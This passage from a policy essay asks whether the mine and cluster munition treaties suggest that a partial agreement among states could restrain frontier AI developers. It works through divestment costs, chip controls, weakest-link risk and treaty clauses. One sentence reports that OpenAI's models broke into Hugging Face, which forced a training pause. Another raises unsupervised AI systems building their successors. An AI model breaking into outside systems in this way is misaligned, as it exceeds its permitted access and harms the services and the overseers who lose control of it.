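5. The restraint would last once governments wanted the technology.

The weapons treaties support a partial-membership agreement on AI only if all five conditions hold. If one fails, governments may still have good reasons for an agreement, such as protecting their own consumers, but they will need other evidence that it would work.

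### Who has drawn the comparison

Scholars who apply the mine and cluster munition treaties to AI mostly write about autonomous weapons, which resemble mines more than chatbots do. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. They want willing states to copy the Oslo talks on cluster munitions by agreeing on a goal first, setting a deadline, allowing votes and admitting campaigners. The resulting treaty would not bind the largest military powers at first, but they argue that "standards, once established, have a way of spreading". As evidence, they cite the damage that using cluster munitions now does to a state's reputation, though this did not stop Russia, Iran or Thailand from using them in the year to mid-2026.

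Kamnerdrat (2026), in *From Landmines to Algorithms*, admires the Ottawa method but explains why campaigners against autonomous weapons, who began in 2013, have not repeated its success. Doctors could show the harm from mines in Cambodian hospitals, while opponents of a ban can still dismiss the harm from autonomous weapons as speculation. The mine campaign drew France and Britain away from the American position, but the campaign against autonomous weapons has not won over any major developer of them. Its members are also divided, because the large advocacy groups pressed academics to drop arguments about arms races and talk only about civilians.

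The first two obstacles also apply to frontier AI. The third could be a bigger problem for AI than for weapons, because fear of a race is one of the main arguments for limits.

People who want to ban superintelligence usually cite other precedents. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* draws on the treaties against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Scher and colleagues add the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, because it dealt with a dangerous technology before armies had adopted it. The United States, Russia and China belong to all of these agreements, so none of them is evidence that a treaty can work without the leading powers. That evidence has to come from the mine and cluster munition treaties.

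### Companies outside the weapons treaties

The main objection to the first premise is that most of the companies had little to give up. The American landmine suppliers had no current orders, Textron had few, and ST Engineering probably had none.

But falling orders can't explain every exit. Hanwha sold a working business whose products the South Korean army still wanted, and Elbit gave up cluster munitions about two months after buying the factory. So the evidence supports a modest version of the premise, that a ban can lead a diversified company to drop a small product, even one its own government wants, if the company hopes for other business or investment in countries that joined the ban. The evidence doesn't cover companies with nothing else to sell.

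### What members could use as pressure

The cluster munitions convention gave outsiders a definition to copy. Norway's Council on Ethics used it to recommend excluding Textron in 2008, before the convention was in force. No treaty gives investors a similar definition or list of forbidden frontier AI models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that the Council of Europe's convention, the only binding AI treaty, covers AI systems in general. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions negotiated or signed it, but doing so gave none of them a duty aimed at general-purpose AI.

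Members of an AI agreement would have more power over sales than members of the weapons treaties had. Those treaties removed a few dozen defence ministries from the market, whereas the European Union can already order a company to withdraw a model from a market of about 450 million people. *Treaty-Following AI* raises the possibility that middle powers could similarly set conditions on access to their markets.

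Members that make chips or chipmaking machines could also restrict supply, whereas no member of the mine treaty could cut off a mine factory's supplies. MIRI argues that AI chips wear out and become obsolete, so if a country were cut off from new ones, its existing stock would gradually become useless. Muhammad Amir disputes this in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He thinks nuclear arms control is a good model for red lines and crisis channels but a poor one for enforcement, because inspectors can examine a centrifuge but not an AI model. Within a year of Washington tightening its chip controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei.

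That example is good evidence that controls won't stop a determined state, but weaker evidence that they don't slow one, since Chinese developers still trail American ones. Using the same controls against American companies would be harder, because Washington could retaliate against the Netherlands or Taiwan.

AI differs most from mines in how hard it is to stigmatize. Campaigners persuaded people that a mine was shameful whoever made it, and most people had no personal use for one. Frontier models help people write letters and software, and their makers promise much more. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, predicts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He has an interest in the claim, but no mine maker could have made a similar claim about mines.

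Campaigners might do better to stigmatise a practice, such as letting AI systems build their successors without supervision. Accidents could help them. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Similarly, Textron's sales suffered after investigators found its bombs at strike sites in Yemen.

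So the second premise holds in part. Members would have stronger means of restricting sales and supplies than the weapons treaties provided, but the stigma would be much weaker.

### What an AI company would have to give up

The companies that stopped making cluster munitions differed from a specialist AI developer in four ways that affect how they respond to pressure.

| | Conglomerate that dropped cluster munitions | Specialist developer such as Anthropic |
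|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue | Very small | Nearly all |
| Substitutes | Other munitions the convention allows | Older or smaller models, which rivals would soon outclass |
| Customers | A few governments | Many businesses, free to leave |
| Need for new capital | Low | Very high |

A ban on using AI to do AI research would threaten the whole of Anthropic, whereas Hanwha sold its submunition business for about 10 billion won and carried on. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic earned that revenue in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier. Nearly all of it depends on the Claude models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus to mean that the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it.

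The need for capital seems to favour the campaigners. Textron could pay for its aircraft and vehicles from its sales, but Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, by Mowshowitz's count. In November 2026 it raised about $81 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. If enough investors refused to buy, the company might have to listen to them. The cost-of-capital formula gives a rough idea of how many investors would have to refuse.

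### The cost of exclusion at $1.75 trillion

Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Its share of a $120 trillion world stock market, x, is therefore about 0.0146. The other assumptions can stay the same as for the $12 billion arms maker: risk aversion of 3, a company-specific variance of 0.09, and a tenth of investors refusing.

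extra return = 3 × 0.0146 × 0.09 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.00044

That is about 4.4 basis points, or $770 million a year on $1.75 trillion. The arms maker's cost was $36,000. Anthropic is about 146 times as large, but its cost is about 21,000 times as large because size raises the cost in two ways. The remaining investors have to make a bigger bet on one company, so they want a higher extra return, and that return applies to a larger company value.

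| Share of investors refusing | Extra return (basis points) | Cost per year on $1.75 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 | $140 million |
| 10% | 4.4 | $770 million |
| 33% | 19 | $3.4 billion |
| 50% | 39 | $6.9 billion |
| 90% | 354 | $62 billion |

The first and third rows roughly match the lowest and highest estimates that Berk and van Binsbergen's slides give for how much money social investors control.

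Even the larger costs are small compared with what Anthropic would lose by complying. If investors normally want a return of 8 percent a year, a permanent cost of $770 million a year lowers the company's value by about $9.6 billion, or 0.55 percent. Giving up frontier models would cost it most of its $1.75 trillion value. If nine-tenths of investors refused to invest, its value would fall by about 30 percent, and shareholders would still do better if the company kept developing frontier models.

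The effect on the money raised is smaller still. A price 0.55 percent lower would have cost Anthropic about $450 million of the $81 billion. Mowshowitz also reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before the sale, so it could have waited for a better price.

The cost estimate depends much more on the assumed volatility than on risk aversion. Berk and van Binsbergen's formula has the same structure as Merton's, and their figures for the stock market imply a risk aversion of about 2.7 instead of 3, which lowers the cost slightly, to $680 million. But Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 the same day, and a company that new may easily have twice the company-specific volatility assumed here. That would quadruple the original estimate to about $3.1 billion a year.

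The formula also covers only one company. The cost to each large AI developer would be higher if investors refused to invest in any of them, but it would still take a very large group of investors to threaten a business on which a company's whole value depends.

Shareholders who stay can't easily change the company from inside either. Berk and van Binsbergen recommend keeping shares and voting them, but Anthropic's special share structure leaves most of the power with its seven founders, so other investors don't have much say in its work on frontier AI.

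### Customers, staff and rivals

Customers could hurt an AI developer much faster than investors could. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has fixed commitments to pay for computing while its customers can leave at any time. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating profit of 11 percent of that, which doesn't count pay in shares as an expense. If costs stayed the same, losing a ninth of its sales would wipe out that profit.

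If customers in member states supplied a fifth of Anthropic's revenue and the agreement barred them from using its models, the company would lose about $13 billion a year at its third-quarter sales rate. That is about 17 times the cost of exclusion by a tenth of investors. Such a loss would be a strong reason to accept conditions such as testing, but no reason to give up the other four-fifths of its revenue.

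Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies look more like Hanwha, since each has a large European business to protect and any one model is a small part of it. A rule that made the marketplaces responsible for the models they sell could therefore work better than one aimed only at the developer. But all three compete with Anthropic, so they might be glad to drop its models and sell their own.

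Staff matter more in AI than in munitions because few people can do the work. Anthropic warned investors that it might lose employees who felt it wasn't living up to its safety mission. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development if that became necessary. They wanted a way to slow every company, rather than asking their own employers to stop.

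The companies' own promises have the same condition. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Motorola set no such condition when it renounced mine components in 1996, and had no reason to, because a rival that kept selling chips for mines gained almost nothing. An AI company that stops alone loses customers, researchers and influence to its competitors. The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would be safer if all of them slowed down but does better by continuing, whatever the others do.

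A treaty can get companies out of a prisoner's dilemma by assuring each one that the rest are bound. A partial-membership agreement can't give that assurance, because the main rivals are outside it. The companies could try to agree on a pause among themselves, but as Lawfare points out, that could break antitrust law. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa gives a slowdown "zero chance" and names Elon Musk as someone who would never join one.

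Amodei seems to have moved both toward and away from restraint. In September 2026 he wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. In November, according to Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The fear of being displaced by other developers is therefore itself a reason to continue.

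The third premise therefore fails for companies built on frontier models, at least if responding means stopping. These companies may well accept outside testing. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to let evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but to take the other steps only when the whole industry does.

### What one remaining developer can do

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished public goods that depend on the total of individual contributions from "weakest-link" goods, which depend on the smallest contribution. His example of a weakest-link good is flood protection on an island where each inhabitant builds a sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so the others gain nothing by building theirs higher.

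Restraint in making mines is the first kind of good, because the harm from mines is roughly additive. If a factory makes 100,000 fewer mines and nobody replaces them, fewer people step on mines, whatever other factories do. So even a partial ban saves lives in proportion to the weapons it prevents.

Some of the danger from AI works similarly. Suppose six developers each independently run a 1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9 percent. If three stop and nobody replaces them, it falls to about 3 percent.

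MIRI warns that the developers most likely to stop are the careful ones. Suppose three careful developers each run a 0.5 percent risk and three careless ones each run a 2 percent risk, for a combined risk of about 7.3 percent. If the careful ones stop, the combined risk falls only to about 5.9 percent. If the careless ones then gain customers and staff, speed up, and run a 2.5 percent risk each, it returns to about 7.3 percent.

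MIRI's main fear is a weakest-link case. It thinks that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods would endanger everyone, so a single developer outside the agreement could cancel the restraint of all the others. On that view, the date of the danger depends only on the fastest developer still working:

T = the smallest of t₁, t₂, … tₙ

If the leading developer needs 24 months to reach a dangerous level of capability, its closest competitor 25 and a third developer 27, stopping only the leader delays the first arrival at that level by one month, and stopping the leading two delays it by three.

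The gap between the leading developers and the next ones is therefore a reasonable first measure of what a partial halt would achieve. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead over China at about seven months. By comparison, the American army's plan to field the M999 shell ran at least six years late, partly because production had to pass from Elbit to Tomer.

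The time gained may be longer than the lag, because followers learn from the leaders' products and publications. If the leaders stopped, the followers would have to find the next steps themselves. But researchers who lost their jobs at the leading companies could take what they know to the followers, which would shorten the lag.

When the danger is misuse of an existing model, rival models can also replace a withdrawn one immediately. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company said rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that had caused concern. A model published for anyone to download is even harder to withdraw, since nobody can recall the copies.

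The value of a few extra months depends on how people use them. Altman has said that development may have to slow so that society has time "to harden" against new capabilities, and seven months could be enough to fix a known weakness in banks' software. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. A partial halt could therefore help society prepare for new capabilities, but it would do little to make superintelligence safe.

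### Governments that already want the technology

The Mine Ban Treaty was more than two decades old when a war in Europe made several members want mines again. An agreement on frontier AI would face that kind of pressure from the start. Amir argues that states now associate AI with survival and military advantage, so each would have to slow down without knowing whether its rivals had done the same. The United States would not accept a freeze unless it could confirm that China was complying, and China would not agree to one while American companies were ahead.

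Governments have accepted strict limits on technology they wanted when they were frightened enough of it. Finke recalls that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or higher. Governments that shared such fears accepted international inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would otherwise have found expensive and intrusive. Finke expects that a stronger belief in the danger of AI would also make governments less protective of their sovereignty.

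Wan and colleagues' data partly support this. They think the most durable inspection regimes arose when undetected cheating would have been catastrophic for the adversaries. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s but none in the 2000s, and the last agreement limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026. So fear can produce lasting limits, but only when the great powers themselves are afraid. The mine treaty's members feared what mines did to civilians, but Finland and Poland left when they came to fear Russia more.

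Amir suggests starting with restraints that benefit a government even if its rivals don't adopt them, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force. A commander has reason to want that rule because a system that escalates by itself endangers its own side. Such rules are likely to last but wouldn't slow the development of frontier models, so the fifth premise is most plausible for the least demanding limits.

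### Four hard cases

The weapons precedent fits some makers of AI far better than others.

Suppose an electronics group with $30 billion in yearly sales makes $50 million a year in profit from software that picks targets for drones. It also hopes to win a $1 billion order from a European ministry, on which it would earn $100 million. If keeping the software meant a more than 50% chance of losing an order like that every year, the group would make more money by dropping it. Hanwha was in a similar situation, and a treaty that defined the software clearly would probably persuade the group to give it up. But Hanwha's employees bought the business and kept it running, and a buyer of software wouldn't need a factory. To prevent that, campaigners would have to ask the group to delete the software instead of selling it.

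Like a tobacco company, a company that sells only frontier models can't drop its product and keep the business. Investors can raise its costs slightly, and a large market can make it accept requirements for testing, documentation and incident reports. The weapons cases give no reason to think it would stop because foreigners asked it to. Its own government can stop it in a day, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models, but a partial agreement would not include that government.

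A frontier AI agreement that the Netherlands joined would legally bind ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, so stigma and divestment wouldn't matter. China is trying to copy ASML's machines, but MIRI describes its progress as slow, so a refusal to supply them would be hard to get around for some years. The refusal would also take effect slowly, because chipmakers would go on using the machines they already have. The weapons treaties are no real guide here, since no member controlled something that every mine factory needed.

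Pressure from investors and customers won't work on a state-run laboratory funded by a defence ministry, just as it wouldn't have worked on Tomer. Members could deny the laboratory chips and perhaps make it harder for it to recruit. The greater risk is that restricting private companies would drive researchers to such a laboratory, where outsiders would know even less about their work. MIRI worries about this because so few researchers can advance the frontier that a handful moving to another country would make a difference.

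### What to write into an agreement

A precise definition should come first, because outsiders can copy it into their own rules. MIRI's limits on training runs are an example, and its *Summary* (2026) includes a separate limit of 10²³ operations for post-training, which adapts a finished model.

Limits of this kind need to be adjustable, unlike the cluster convention's limit on submunitions. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safely relaxing the limit. A fixed end date alone would be risky, because developers who expected the agreement to lapse could use the time to prepare to speed up.

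An explicit financing clause in an AI treaty would avoid the dispute over whether a ban on assistance covers investment, which members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions have never settled. The clause should cover investment in companies, because if it covers only the forbidden activity, investors can claim not to know where their money goes. This matters most for diversified groups such as Microsoft. Investors in a specialist AI developer could not object that their money really pays for other products, as they might with a weapons maker that also builds helicopters.

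The clause should focus on new share issues, bonds, loans and long-term cloud computing contracts. It also needs to state whether it covers index funds and set a date for publishing the list of companies, because Belgian campaigners waited more than ten years for theirs. Based on the earlier calculation, the clause won't make a developer stop, but it can give banks and insurers a clear reason to turn developers down and make a conglomerate's smaller AI products more trouble than they are worth.

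An AI treaty would gain more from including countries that supply the AI industry than from including a larger number of states with no AI industry. The Marshall Islands and Tonga strengthened the mine treaty's claim to be universal, but the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could change what non-members can build. These suppliers would also bear most of the burden of lost sales and retaliation, so the other members should share it. MIRI also suggests sharing monitoring costs, which are heaviest for small countries, and offering members access to supervised computing.

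The agreement also needs a plan for displacement, which the weapons treaties lacked. When a company exits, members could forbid it to sell the model, research team or computing contracts to anyone who intends to continue. MIRI would also stop outsiders from renting members' computers for banned work, apply the restrictions to members' citizens wherever they live, and pay for former developers to move into safer research. KDI and Tomer could not have taken over so easily if South Korea and Israel had been members with rules like these. Because both countries were outside the treaties, rules on members' companies would have made no difference to KDI and Tomer, which is another reason to recruit the countries that hold the chips.

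Members will want the option to withdraw, and they will have to choose a notice period. Finke recommends four months. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. The mine treaty requires six months, and MIRI's draft requires twelve. Finke's figure assumes that the NATO countries and China have all joined, and members of a smaller agreement would probably need to react to outsiders more often.

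The notice requirement did little to slow the states that left the mine treaty. Finland has lost more time because it had destroyed its old mines and has to start again. Similarly, a member of an AI agreement that had moved its large clusters under joint supervision, as MIRI proposes, would need time to rebuild after leaving, while a member that had only promised not to use its clusters could start using them the next day.
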